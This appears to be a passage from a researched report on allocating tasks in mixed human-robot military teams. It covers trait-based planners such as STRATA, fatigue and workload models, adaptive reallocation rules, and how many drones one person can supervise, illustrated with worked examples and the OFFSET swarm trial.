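Take a platoon of 25 with an average effectiveness of 80%, which makes it worth 20 fully rested soldiers. The task needs the equivalent of 18. Suppose each soldier's score has a standard deviation of 11.2 points, and that this comes from a shared part of 5 points and an individual part of 10. Assuming bell curves, the chance of falling short depends heavily on how the planner treats that spread:

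| Assumption | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of falling short |
|---|---|---|
| All variation is individual | 0.56 soldiers | 0.02% |
| Shared part of 5 points, individual part of 10 | 1.35 soldiers | 7% |
| All variation is shared, as in STRATA | 2.80 soldiers | 24% |

A planner that assumes independence would treat the platoon as a near certainty. STRATA's formula errs in the safer direction, but it could make the planner turn down a platoon that is good enough. The formula also gives 12 members from each of two species half the variance of 24 from one, so a planner with a tight limit on uncertainty has a reason to mix species. A commander should want this mixing if the species are platoons that slept at different times.

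The same issue appears in the group's later paper, *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures* (Rudolph, Chernova and Ravichandar, 2021). It repeats the formula, then tests the plans on 10,000 simulated emergencies, apparently drawing each robot's traits separately. Fifteen robots had to put out a fire and clear debris. Based on the printed averages and variances, the recommended plan has about a 43% chance of completing both jobs if all robots of a species share one draw of traits, and about 71% if the robots vary independently.

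Their main idea is that a planner should sometimes seek risk. It should prefer a consistent member when members are good enough on average, but when nobody is, an erratic member offers a better chance. Of the two medics in the discussion of proficiency scores, the consistent medic A, who scores 80, was the better choice for a task that needs 70. For a task that needs 85, A has about a 16% chance of succeeding and the less predictable medic B, who scores 83, has about a 45% chance. The arithmetic is sound, but in this case the planner should report to the leader that both odds are poor, since evacuating the casualty may be better than relying on either medic.

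### A thousand simulated agents and a game of capture the flag

Ravichandar and colleagues tested STRATA on 1,000 simulated agents, split into five species of 200, with eight tasks and five traits. They compared it with a 2017 method by Prorok, Hsieh and Kumar, in which a species either has a trait or lacks it. Under that method, a soldier with 60 rounds and one with 600 would both be recorded only as having ammunition.

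| Goal | Runs in which STRATA found a solution | Runs in which the yes-or-no method did |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 79 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Minimum matching | 85 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

STRATA also matched the requirements more closely on average in the runs that succeeded. The comparison favoured STRATA because the requirements were amounts, which the researchers had to convert crudely into yes-or-no values for the older method. It still shows that representing amounts matters when tasks require them. The researchers had generated each set of requirements from a random assignment, so a solution always existed, but STRATA failed to find one within its allotted search in 15 to 21 runs out of 100.

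The second test was a computer game of capture the flag, played 500 times. Each team had 12 agents, three from each of four species, and a planner divided them among defending, attacking and healing. Teams that used STRATA won significantly more games than they lost against both the yes-or-no method and random assignment.

The game was a weak test of non-cumulative traits. The required minimum speed was zero, and the required minimum viewing distance was 10 metres, while every species averaged at least 15 metres. Every species therefore passed both checks, and only health and ammunition distinguished them for the planner. The researchers also used experiments to find which mix of traits each role needed, but an army can rarely repeat a battle to do the same.

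No people took part in either test. Ravichandar and colleagues suggest that soldiers, pilots and medics could each be treated as a species with uncertain traits. They call STRATA promising for such teams but say they had not evaluated it with any.

### What later planners added

STRATA assigns members to tasks that all happen at once. *An Interleaved Approach to Trait-Based Task Allocation and Scheduling* (2021) introduced ITAGS, which gives each robot its own traits and plans the order of the tasks. Separate traits for each individual let a planner record that one medic slept and another didn't. The TRAITS planner by Park and colleagues added traits that run out. It returns the assignment, start and finish times, and a route for every robot.

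Other work addresses how to set the requirements, since few commanders could say how much of each trait a road watch needs, though they can say whom they would send. *Resource-Aware Adaptation of Heterogeneous Strategies for Coalition Formation* (2021) estimates the requirements from experts' assignments for earlier teams, then applies them to a new team, allowing for several ways of doing the same task. *Inferring Implicit Trait Preferences for Task Allocation in Heterogeneous Teams* (2023) looks for preferences that experts follow without stating them. This could capture some of what a good sergeant knows, but it could also reproduce the sergeant's bad habits.

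A section leader must also be able to question a plan. *CE-MRS* (2024) generates contrastive explanations, which compare the chosen trait-based plan with an alternative. For example, the leader could ask why the medic is going to the road instead of staying in reserve, and learn that the supervisor can no longer handle four drones.

All of these planners were built for robots. A separate line of research at Purdue University includes people from the start. Wang, Zhao and Min (2023), in *Initial Task Allocation for Multi-Human Multi-Robot Teams with Attention-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated robots that photograph possible threats and people who judge whether each one is real. Their formula for a person's accuracy starts from guessing:

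chance of a correct answer = 0.5 + cognitive ability × skill × fatigue factor × load factor × difficulty factor

The fatigue factor is 1 for the first hour of work, 0.64 after four hours and 0.16 after eight. The load factor is 1 when the person is busy 45% to 65% of the time, and falls to about 0.5 for someone with nothing to do or no free time. The planner learned by trial and error which person should get which pictures. Across 500 new scenarios for each of two team sizes, with up to five people and seven robots, it scored significantly better than dividing the pictures equally or at random.

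The form of the equation is more useful than its numbers. With those numbers, a fresh operator in the middle of the ability and skill ranges would get an easy, clear picture right only about 65% of the time. The best possible operator's accuracy would drop from nearly 100% to 58% over an eight-hour shift. Real analysts surely do better. Wang and colleagues planned a study with real users to refine the model.

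Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, make a stronger objection to adding people up like robots. In supervisory teams, people mostly change how well robots do their tasks instead of doing tasks themselves, and helping one robot leaves less help for the others. In their simulation, an operator who specialises in drones cuts the time a drone needs on site to 65% of normal, but raises a ground robot's time to 120%. That operator has no fixed value to enter in a table like Q, because the operator's effect depends on the robot.

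Unlike STRATA, their planner also accounts for the possibility that a robot may not know whether an operator is free. The robot can use some of its limited radio capacity to ask. With 16 robots, six simulated operators and 112 tasks, the planner achieved about 10 percentage points more of the mission's value than the best competing method, but an older planner did better with four robots and two operators. A section the size of the invented one may therefore gain little from the added complexity.

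### Auctions, integer programs and the size of the team

In an auction, the planner or a robot announces a task, members bid their estimates of what it would take them, and the lowest bidder gets it. If one drone is 3 minutes from the road and another is 8, the first one wins. No central computer has to know everything about every member. Ravichandar and colleagues object that auctions need a lot of communication and scale poorly with the number of robots. Auctions also struggle with joint tasks, because the supervisor's bid for the road is useless unless some drones win too. Letting whole groups bid solves this, but there are many possible groups.

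In an auction, a soldier can't submit a bid every few seconds, so software would have to bid on the soldier's behalf, using the same estimates of fatigue and load that a central planner would need. An auction changes who does the calculation but doesn't improve those estimates.

Integer programming expresses the problem as a set of equations in which every entry of X must be a whole number. It is especially useful for armed teams because it easily handles hard rules, such as requiring at least one person with authority on the judging task. A solver can also often prove that it has found the best plan, which STRATA cannot guarantee.

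Requiring whole numbers makes large problems slow to solve, so planners often allow fractions and round the result afterwards, as Rudolph and colleagues do. Rounding is harmless when the answer is 57.3 drones. At 22:00 after the short night, however, the fractional solution would send the supervisor and 0.22 of the medic. Rounding to the nearest whole number would leave the medic behind and the road short of supervision.

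Planners take such shortcuts because there are so many possible plans. The invented section has ten members, and each can go to one of three tasks or stay in reserve, which gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, plans. Treating the drones as interchangeable, and the carriers too, cuts this to 89,600, all of which a laptop can check. A platoon of 30 soldiers has more than a billion billion possible plans if the planner treats each soldier as different, but only 5,456 if it treats them all as the same.

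This is the main computational reason to group people into species, but it conflicts with the reasons for modelling them as individuals. A reasonable compromise is to treat soldiers as interchangeable for tasks that nearly anyone can do, and as individuals for the few tasks that depend on a qualification, authority or being awake.

Forming groups for several tasks at once is strongly NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the team's size, even when all the quantities involved are small. Individual cases can still be easy, and a planner rarely needs the perfect answer. For a section, the computation is easy, and uncertainty about whether the supervisor can handle three drones or five matters far more than the last 1% of efficiency.

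### The person as a sensor

A planner can assess how far to trust what people report instead of listing what they can do. The Army Research Laboratory's Privileged Sensing Framework takes this approach. It treats the human as "a special class of sensor" instead of the final judge of every decision, according to R&D World's *New Study Challenges Long-Accepted Views on Human-Autonomy Interaction* (2017), which carries the laboratory's own account. Saab, the Swedish defence company, has proposed building on the framework to represent people in mixed teams.

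Engineers already combine sensors by giving more weight to the reliable ones. In *Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)*, Marathe, Files and colleagues (2017) apply this method to people. The software estimates how reliable a person is at the moment and gives their judgement less weight in the joint decision when that estimate is low. Marathe and colleagues argue that most systems treat human input as if it had no noise, although people's performance varies widely, even from one action to the next.

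A planner can use Bayes' rule to combine a person's judgement with a machine's. Suppose a drone's software reports that a vehicle is not hostile, but the supervisor thinks it is. The odds were even before these reports, the software is right 80% of the time and the rested supervisor 90%, and their errors are independent. The odds that the vehicle is hostile are then (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 2.25, or about 69%. If the planner decides that the supervisor is tired and only 70% reliable, the odds fall to 0.58, or about 37%. The combined answer changes from hostile to not hostile, although both reports are the same as before.

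Treating people as sensors avoids some of STRATA's problems. The planner doesn't need a complete list of a person's traits or a clean boundary between species, and it can adjust to a bad hour as well as a bad night. It also doesn't assume, as is common, that a human can always catch the machine's mistakes. But a sensor only supplies information, so the framework can help decide whose view of the vehicle to believe, while the section still needs another method to decide who carries the water. A sensor also has no authority, yet the laboratory insists that the framework keeps the human as the central authority. This is compatible with letting software discount the human's judgement only if the weighted answer is advice that the leader is free to reject.

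The evidence for the framework is thin. *The Privileged Sensing Framework* (2018) reports higher accuracy and throughput in proof-of-concept simulations. The laboratory mentions further studies on driving, target detection, and command and control, and it planned more tests.

Marathe and colleagues tested one component, the confidence score, on people. Participants watched pictures flash past while software estimated from their brain signals which pictures showed a target. When the researchers kept only the high-confidence results, errors on targets and on background pictures fell to nearly zero, but errors on other objects, which participants were supposed to ignore, stayed high at every level of confidence. Having people label the low-confidence pictures by hand reduced all three kinds of error. The confidence score was therefore useful for some pictures and misleading for others, and a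 planner could not identify the misleading cases in advance.

Marathe and colleagues also warn that wearable sensors often give inconsistent or invalid data outside the laboratory. Saab's proposal depends on the same kind of estimate. The company is coordinating a project to build mission-planning software for teams of unmanned aircraft. The project runs until June 2028 and has about 6.1 million Swedish kronor from the innovation agency Vinnova (Vinnova's *Automated Human-AI Interaction and Mission Planning with UAS Teams*). A good test of the sensor idea would be to show tired operators and the software the same vehicles, then count how often discounting the operator's judgement removes a mistake and how often it discards a correct objection.

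## How does the plan change when people tire or become overloaded?

A planner adapts to tired or overloaded people by repeating five steps. It estimates each person's state, predicts how well they would perform under different assignments, compares those assignments, moves tasks if the gain is large enough, and waits for the change to take effect. Researchers call this adaptive allocation. In tests with real people, it has done better than random assignment. It has also done better than a fixed plan, though less clearly. But the test missions lasted minutes, so they provide little evidence about people who have been on duty all night.

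### The loop

Suppose the drone supervisor in the invented section is watching four drones and starts to answer alerts more slowly than usual. The planner treats the slower answers as a sign of overload and predicts how many alerts the supervisor would miss with four, three or two drones. If a change looks worthwhile, the planner makes it and waits a few minutes before measuring again.

The planner can relieve the supervisor by holding back some of the work, leaving more decisions to the machine, or giving tasks to somebody else. Holding work back slows the team down, leaving decisions to the machine lets more of its errors through, and handing tasks over distracts two people at once.

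None of these changes to the plan replaces sleep. Taking two drones away from the supervisor lowers their load within minutes but doesn't change their score from SAFTE, the military sleep model. A planner that tracked only load might then give the drones back while the supervisor was just as tired as before.

### Holding work back

Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, treat a person as a server in a queue, whose speed depends on how busy they have recently been. The person's state is a number between 0 and 1:

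change in state = (busy − state) / τ

Here "busy" is 1 while the person works and 0 while they are idle, and τ sets how long past work affects them. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people completed tasks fastest after a moderate amount of recent work and took longer after less or more.

The software in this model never discards a task and only decides when the person gets the next one. Savla and Frazzoli prove that releasing a task only when the person's state is below a fixed threshold lets the person keep up with as fast a stream of work as any other timing would allow.

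In an invented example, checking a detection takes the supervisor 1 + 4 × (state − 0.5)² minutes, and τ is 30 minutes. A supervisor who works without pause slows to two minutes per detection, or 30 an hour. With a threshold of about 0.71, the supervisor rests for about half a minute after each detection and checks 36 an hour.

The threshold matters most after a burst of work. If 33 detections arrive every hour, the supervisor can normally keep up without the threshold. But a long backlog forces the supervisor to work continuously, which slows them to 30 detections an hour, so the backlog keeps growing even after the burst ends. With the threshold, the backlog shrinks by about three detections an hour.

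The proof assumes that tasks are identical, arrive on a fixed schedule and can wait. Savla and Frazzoli's *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators* also assumes a fixed schedule. In combat, detections come in clusters, and a vehicle may be out of sight before the supervisor's half-minute rest ends. The rule therefore suits a backlog of recorded footage better than urgent requests, which need a way to move ahead of waiting tasks.

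### Leaving cases to the machine

Some cases need not reach a person at all. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, give a rule for choosing which ones should. For each case, the software calculates:

value of referral = expected cost of the machine's decision − expected cost of the person's decision at that load

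The person becomes less accurate as they receive more cases, so the software tries every possible number of referrals. For each number, it picks the cases with the highest values and adds those values up. It then chooses the number with the largest total.

Suppose a drone system has detected three vehicles and puts the chance that each is hostile at 40% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C. Missing a hostile vehicle costs 12 points and a false alarm costs 8, as in Kaza and colleagues' experiment. The supervisor's accuracy at each load is invented:

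| Cases referred | Hostile vehicles recognised | False alarm rate | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 5% | 3.9 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 85% | 8% | 3.7 | 2.6 | 0.4 | **6.3** |
| 3 | 75% | 20% | 2.6 | 1.6 | −0.5 | 3.7 |

The software should refer only A and B to the supervisor. C has a positive value in the first two rows, but referring it too would make the supervisor so much worse at A and B that the total would fall.

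Kaza and colleagues tested the rule on people, who had two minutes per round to classify objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. They used a first group of 18 to measure accuracy at different loads. A second group of 14 then worked under both the rule and a "blind" baseline, which sent them seven of the 30 objects at random. The rule selected which objects to send, usually nine or fewer, and the penalty for errors was significantly lower than under the baseline. In a separate simulation, the penalty was at least 15% lower.

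Most of that gain probably came from choosing the right cases, since a version that chose the cases but kept their number constant did almost as well in the simulation. That helps planners, because a constant load is simpler to arrange.

The accuracy figures are less reliable for people who struggle. Kaza and colleagues excluded anyone who finished less than 55% of their objects, which removed 10 of the first 28 participants. Participants could also rest between rounds, so the experiment measured time pressure without fatigue. When people ran out of time, the system labelled the remaining objects at random, which accounts for much of the measured fall in accuracy.

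Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, add a queue for human review. In their model, a case should go to a person only if the expected harm from a machine error outweighs the burden of review plus the delay it causes for later cases. As the queue grows, the machine therefore keeps cases it would otherwise have referred. If the machine becomes less reliable, more cases should go to people, but past a certain point no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing endlessly.

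This mathematics is for civilian services such as fraud checks, and it does not include reviewer fatigue. In an armed team, the machine would decide more cases alone at the busiest moments, which is awkward. In the invented section, only a person may judge engagement requests, so a planner could use either rule to sort detections but not to take those requests away from the leader.

### Software that manages a team

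An autonomous manager is software that monitors a team's performance and moves tasks between its members. Mobility Engineering's *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* describes one that moved tasks between an analyst and automation, based on task performance and the analyst's physiological signals.

A manager needs some theory of how people respond to work. *Using cognitive agents to design dynamic task allocation systems* (Fisher, Frame and Stevens) compares five managers on simulated workers. Pairs of workers shared four linked jobs: spotting which target to look for, searching a display for it, listening for it on the radio, and deciding whether to act. The manager could divide the jobs differently after every ten trials.

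One manager assumed that each worker's accuracy at a job never changed, and another used only the latest ten trials. A third assumed that accuracy fell steadily as the number of jobs rose, and a fourth that it peaked at a moderate number. The last assigned jobs at random, as a baseline. Fisher and colleagues ran each manager 500 times with each of five kinds of worker.

The managers did best when their assumptions about the workers were correct. When the assumptions were wrong, the simplest manager, which assumed constant accuracy, did better than the others. It did moderately well with several kinds of worker, while the two load-based managers did poorly with workers whose accuracy didn't depend on load. An army that doesn't know how load affects its soldiers should probably start with the constant-accuracy manager.

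When workers could tire, no manager did much better than assigning jobs at random. None of the five managers modelled fatigue, because the researchers couldn't estimate its parameters reliably with their software. The managers also couldn't let both workers in a simulated pair recover at once. With the published settings, a worker recovers while doing one job and tires while doing two or more. Each pair had four jobs, so the manager could only choose who got tired.

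Stevens, Fisher and Frame (2023), in *A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation*, built a more detailed model of a person doing the same four jobs. They used ACT-R, a program that simulates vision, memory and movement as separate modules, each with limited capacity. Eight people did the jobs for 30 minutes at an easy level and 30 at a hard one. The hard level slowed them down but had no significant effect on their accuracy, and they rated their workload almost the same at both levels.

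The model's most useful output is a timeline of load. Searching the display and making the final decision caused the sharpest peaks, but listening to the radio at the hard level caused the longest stretch of high load. Which job a manager should take away therefore depends on whether the aim is to prevent a brief overload or reduce the total load.

Stevens and colleagues also suggest that a manager could move a task before a predicted decline instead of waiting for mistakes. They haven't tested this, and half-hour sessions can't show whether the model would predict a decline after six hours.

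### Several people and many robots

A planner can start without a fixed theory of each worker and learn which assignments work, either by practising in simulation or by updating its estimates from people's results. In *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams*, Jo, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this for two people watching cameras on moving robots. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, had a nursing robot choose which of two people to ask for help when it got stuck. Yuan and colleagues dealt with unreliable communication in a simulation where drones and ground robots shared a few operators.

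| Work | People | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching camera feeds | 32 real people in pairs | Three feeds each throughout | Mean score of 404 with sensor-based changes, 372 without |
| Helping a nursing robot | 20 real people in pairs | Random choice of helper | Robot's problems solved in time: 85%, against 69% |
| Supervising drones and ground robots | Two to six simulated operators | Five other planners | About 10 points more mission value than the best rival in the largest scenario; behind one rival in the smallest |

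The camera result is the least certain of the three. The methods differed only at the 0.10 level of significance, which is looser than the usual 0.05. Scores under the controller also fell in the last of three rounds, though not significantly.

Jo and colleagues also had pairs agree on a division of the feeds beforehand and keep to it. Those pairs scored 1.03 on a scale where 1 is average. The full trained controller scored only slightly higher, at 1.04. It combined two wearable sensors, a face camera, people's own ratings and a chance to refuse each change. Fisher and colleagues cite research that dividing up work during a task can disrupt people because they have to monitor themselves and each other. Agreeing on the division beforehand avoids most of this disruption.

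The nursing robot's rule balances skill against fairness. For each person, the software computes:

score = match with the job × (reward for speed − share of the repair time so far)

The reward is urgency × (1 + speed) / (1 + urgency), where speed is 1 − (the person's average time / a time limit). A person's score is this reward minus their share of the work done so far. Suppose two people match a repair job perfectly, its urgency is 1 and the limit is 100 seconds. Ana averages 40 seconds and has done 60% of the repair work, so her score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Ben averages 60 seconds and has done 40%, so his score is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and he gets the job although he is slower.

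This rule reduced the robot's total time waiting for help from 313 to 258 seconds compared with random choice, and both people kept solving Sudoku puzzles, their main job, at the same pace. But random choice is an easy baseline to beat because one person was beside the robot and succeeded almost every time, while the other worked through a screen and couldn't lift anything. Sending all the lifting to the person in the room might have achieved much of the same reduction. Each trial took about ten minutes, and Genua and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't account for fatigue or cognitive load.

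Information about people goes out of date, a problem the laboratory pairs didn't have, so Yuan and colleagues' robots can check whether an operator is free. In one example, a robot waiting for help with a difficult task finds that the operator is busy and switches to a task it can do alone. When communication was missing or late 30% of the time, their planner scored about 22 points higher than a version that didn't adjust to which reports had arrived.

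Outdated information is a bigger problem for cognitive load than for sleepiness. An estimate of the supervisor's load is useless after half an hour of radio silence, but a planner can calculate a SAFTE forecast the evening before and store a copy on every machine.

### Letting people choose their own work

Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, leave the person free to do any job and assign jobs only to the robot. The person can say, for example, "do the upper part of the tree", and a large language model converts the request into a score for each job. The score is 0.01 if the person wants the robot to do the job, 100 if the person wants to keep it, and 1 otherwise. The software multiplies this score by others, such as one based on how easily the person can reach the object, and the robot takes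 the job with the lowest product above zero.

A zero blocks the robot from a job altogether. The software uses zeros for jobs the robot can't do and for objects the person is already handling. A military version could do the same for jobs that require a person's authority.

Fourteen real people assembled puzzle figures with one robot arm. When they could choose their own jobs, they finished sooner, spent less time waiting and felt less frustrated than when the baseline assigned jobs to both the person and the robot. Of the 14 people, 12 preferred to choose. They were faster partly because they did more of the work, placing an average of 8.7 of the 14 pieces instead of seven. In this comparison, an experimenter had to tell the system which pieces people had placed.

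The language model interpreted every request correctly, though puzzle pieces of different shapes and colours are easier to describe than stretches of road. Saying "take the northern half" would be quicker for the drone supervisor than filling in a workload questionnaire. But this only works if the supervisor notices that they need help, so the planner should still monitor for slower answers.

### Two drones at four in the morning

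After the short night, the supervisor's estimated capacity falls from 3.8 drones at 22:00 to 2.8 at 04:00, but there are still four to watch. The medic could take one at most. Suppose, though, that a neighbouring section has a rested supervisor who is watching two drones and could take two more.

The planner now compares handing over two drones with leaving things alone. Assume that each drone raises six alerts an hour. The tired supervisor misses 25% of them with four drones and 10% with two, while the rested colleague misses 5% with two drones and 10% with four. The handover takes ten minutes, during which the two of them miss half of all alerts. These figures are invented, but a planner would need real ones for each item. The table gives the expected number of missed alerts across all six drones:

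| Time until the shift ends | Leave things alone | Hand over two drones |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 1 hour | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 2 hours | 13.2 | 9.6 |

The handover is worthwhile only if more than 48 minutes of the shift remain. If a relief arrives at 04:30, the planner should keep the current assignment.

The answer depends heavily on the share of alerts the tired supervisor misses with four drones, which is the hardest figure to know. If it is 15% rather than 25%, the handover takes four hours to become worthwhile. SAFTE doesn't predict this figure, and laboratory vigilance tests are only a rough guide to it. As Wohleber (2019) points out in *Vigilance and Automation*, people operating several drones switch between subtasks with help from automation, which standard vigilance tests don't involve.

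The ten minutes of missed alerts represent lost situation awareness. Software can transfer control of a drone almost instantly, but the colleague won't know that the white van has already driven past twice unless the supervisor remembers to say so. Handing over one continuous half of the road instead of every other drone helps, because each person then needs to know less about what is happening on the other's stretch.

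Explaining all this is also work for someone who is already tired. On the earlier IMPRINT scores, handling a radio message in a quiet moment would bring the supervisor's load to 40.6. With the overload threshold lowered for fatigue, that load is under the limit of 46 at 22:00 but over the limit of about 33 at 04:00. The lowered threshold is a guess, but if it is roughly right, the supervisor could manage a spoken handover early in the night but not when they most need one. A planner with a sleep forecast could instead move the drones at midnight.

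### Reacting too fast

A planner that responds to every change in load can make things worse. Suppose each drone adds 18 points to the supervisor's load and the limit is 60, so the supervisor can handle three drones but not four. Every 30 seconds, the planner checks the average load over the last 90 seconds. It takes a drone away if the average is above 60 and gives one back if it is below.

| Time | Average load | What the planner does | Drones left |
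|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 72 | Takes one away | 3 |
| 30 s | 66 | Takes one away | 2 |
| 60 s | 54 | Gives one back | 3 |
| 90 s | 48 | Gives one back | 4 |
| 120 s | 54 | Has none left to give back | 4 |
| 150 s | 66 | Takes one away | 3 |

The first change solved the problem, but at 30 seconds most of the data in the average still came from before that change. The cycle repeats every 150 seconds, with four handovers each time, so the supervisor never gets a stable understanding of what is happening on the road.

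Separate limits for taking drones away and giving them back would stop this. If the planner gives a drone back only when the average falls below 40, it settles on three drones after three changes. If it also waits 90 seconds after each change, so that the average contains only new data, it needs one change. However, it then responds more slowly when the load really does jump again.

Researchers have taken some precautions of this kind. Jo and colleagues' controller changed the camera feeds only during breaks between rounds, and Yuan and colleagues' simulation penalises switching operators. Kaza and colleagues recommend considering the constant-load version of their rule, partly because swings in load may cause stress and fatigue. But Yuan and colleagues chose their penalty instead of measuring it on people, and an army would need to time real handovers before setting its own. There is no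 reason to reconsider the plan every 30 seconds if a ten-minute handover is expected to take 48 minutes to produce a net benefit.

### From the factory to combat

Factories have more experience with physical fatigue. Merlo and colleagues describe systems that give a job to a robot when a worker's posture becomes unsafe, and others that estimate fatigue from movement or muscle signals. One system calculates an index of physical wear from the worker's posture and how long they hold it. When the index passes a safe limit, the robot takes over until the worker has recovered.

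This approach should also work in combat when a robot can do the same physical job as the soldier. On the 5% slope in the earlier marching example, the machine-gunner carrying 40 kg uses about 900 watts. Moving 20 kg to a ground carrier cuts that to about 730 watts, close to the 725-watt level above which energy use starts to drift upwards. The planner can calculate this from the route and the load, without a sensor on the gunner.

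The factory's limits and sensors are much less likely to carry over. A posture score from a workbench wasn't designed for someone crawling under a pack, and muscle signals don't measure lost sleep. The factory can slow the line while a worker recovers, but a section under attack can't choose when to rest. If the carrier breaks down, the gunner has to take back the 20 kg and may be more tired than before. No robot may take over judging engagement requests, however tired the section leader gets, so the planner has to find another person with the authority to do it.

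## How many machines can one person supervise?

In field trials, the number of machines per person has ranged from less than one to 174. The low figure comes from robots that soldiers had to steer, and the high one from a swarm that carried out group orders. The standard fan-out formula, which estimates this number, works best between these extremes, when one person attends to a handful of similar machines one at a time.

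### Neglect time and interaction time

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed fan-out as a measure in 2003. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give the usual formula:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with the machine.

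Suppose each drone in the invented section flies for 90 seconds before it needs the supervisor, who then spends 15 seconds on it. While one drone flies unattended, the supervisor can deal with 90 / 15 = 6 others. One person can therefore supervise (90 + 15) / 15 = 7 drones.

Better autonomy and better controls have the same effect in this formula. Doubling the neglect time to 180 seconds raises the number of drones one person can supervise to 13, and so does halving the interaction time to 7.5 seconds. A stricter standard lowers the number. If the section leader wants the supervisor back at each drone's picture within 60 seconds, the neglect time can't exceed 60 seconds and the limit is five drones, even if they could be left alone for longer.

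The formula also assumes identical machines. For a mixed group, a planner can add up the share of the supervisor's time that each machine takes, interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time), and keep the total below 100%. Each drone takes 15 / 105, or 14%. A ground carrier that needs 30 seconds of help after every 30 seconds of driving takes 50%. Along with one carrier, the supervisor could just about manage three drones (93% in total), but not four (107%).

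### Why seven drones are too many

With seven drones, the supervisor is busy every second, and the schedule works only if the drones need help strictly in turn.

Switching between drones also takes time. If the supervisor needs five seconds to find the next drone on the map and remember what it was doing, each intervention takes 20 seconds. The formula then gives (90 + 20) / 20 = 5.5, so one person can supervise five drones.

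Drones need help at irregular intervals, so sometimes two need it at once and one has to wait. Factories have the same problem when one mechanic looks after several machines, and the standard queueing formula for that case works here too. The table is based on random, exponentially distributed times, with averages of 90 seconds for a drone operating alone and 20 seconds for each intervention.

| Drones | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for help |
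|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 8 seconds |
| 4 | 64% | 14 seconds |
| 5 | 76% | 22 seconds |
| 7 | 91% | 44 seconds |

If the average wait has to stay below 15 seconds, one person can supervise at most four drones. In Wang and colleagues' model, simulated operators were most accurate when they were busy 45% to 65% of the time, which also suggests three or four drones, though the model's numbers are rough.

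Fatigue lengthens the wait for the supervisor by a larger proportion than it lengthens each intervention. If the supervisor works at 76.7% of full speed, as in the earlier example of a short night, an intervention takes 26 seconds instead of 20. With four drones, the average wait then rises from 14 seconds to 24.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that each drone runs into trouble independently of the others. A jammer can stop all four at once, and the last drone then waits a minute while the supervisor deals with the other three.

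Machines that work closely together need even more help. Taranta and colleagues describe an example from earlier research in which two vehicles push on the corners of a box. The operator has to alternate between them, moving one and then straightening the box with the other. The operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when they work independently, but it can grow faster when they have to be carefully coordinated. Neglect time measured on a drone flying alone may therefore be too long for a drone that has to keep its place in a formation.

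### Commanding by plays

Much of this calculation no longer applies when a supervisor gives orders to groups of machines. In a "play", a term from American football, one order starts a preset manoeuvre that the software divides among the machines. OFFSET, a swarm programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, used plays and called them tactics. Taranta and colleagues, who built one of its two main systems, demonstrated one user controlling 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

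Suppose a supervisor takes 60 seconds to order a group of drones to search a building, and the group then works alone for ten minutes. If each group counts as one machine, the formula gives (600 + 60) / 60 = 11 groups. The supervisor could oversee 110 drones in groups of ten, or 220 in groups of twenty, with the same amount of work.

The number of drones matters again when some of them need individual help. If three drones in every group get stuck and each takes 20 seconds to free, the interaction time per group doubles to two minutes and the supervisor can handle only six groups. With plays, the supervisor's limit therefore depends on how many orders they have to give and how many problems they have to fix.

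### A swarm at Fort Campbell

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET's final exercise, held in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for urban training. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

Their swarm consisted of small, cheap drones and ground robots. It searched the town for coded markers that stood for hostile people, explosives, useful intelligence and high-value targets. The commander stood in a room with no view of the swarm and saw a virtual model of the town through a headset. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan divided into phases, and the commander started the phases one by one. The commander could also issue other tactics, either choosing the vehicles or letting the software pick suitable ones nearby. Two commanders took turns, in shifts of one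 to three and a half hours.

The "100" includes virtual vehicles. On the main days when one person was in command, the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus virtual ones that looked the same to the commander. On November 16, with 30 virtual vehicles added, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though not necessarily all at once, since a drone's battery lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Both commanders worked side by side to run the largest swarm, which had 110 drones, 30 ground vehicles and 50 virtual vehicles. They deployed 110 of the 190.

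The researchers estimated the commander's load every five seconds with the five-component algorithm described earlier, and counted 60 or above as overload. The commander was overloaded in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (about 3%), or roughly half an hour in 17 hours of data. The load never fell low enough to count as underload.

The count of vehicles was a poor guide to which shifts would be hard:

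| Shift in November 2021 | Vehicles | Who was measured | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | 26 virtual | Commander 1 | 9.5% |
| 14th | About 90 real, plus virtual | Commander 1 | 0.5% |
| 16th | 91 real, later 30 virtual as well | Commander 2 | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | Up to 125 virtual, then 81 real and 30 virtual | Commander 2 | 6.1% |
| 18th, 13:30 | 140 real, 50 virtual | Commander 1, sharing command | 0% |

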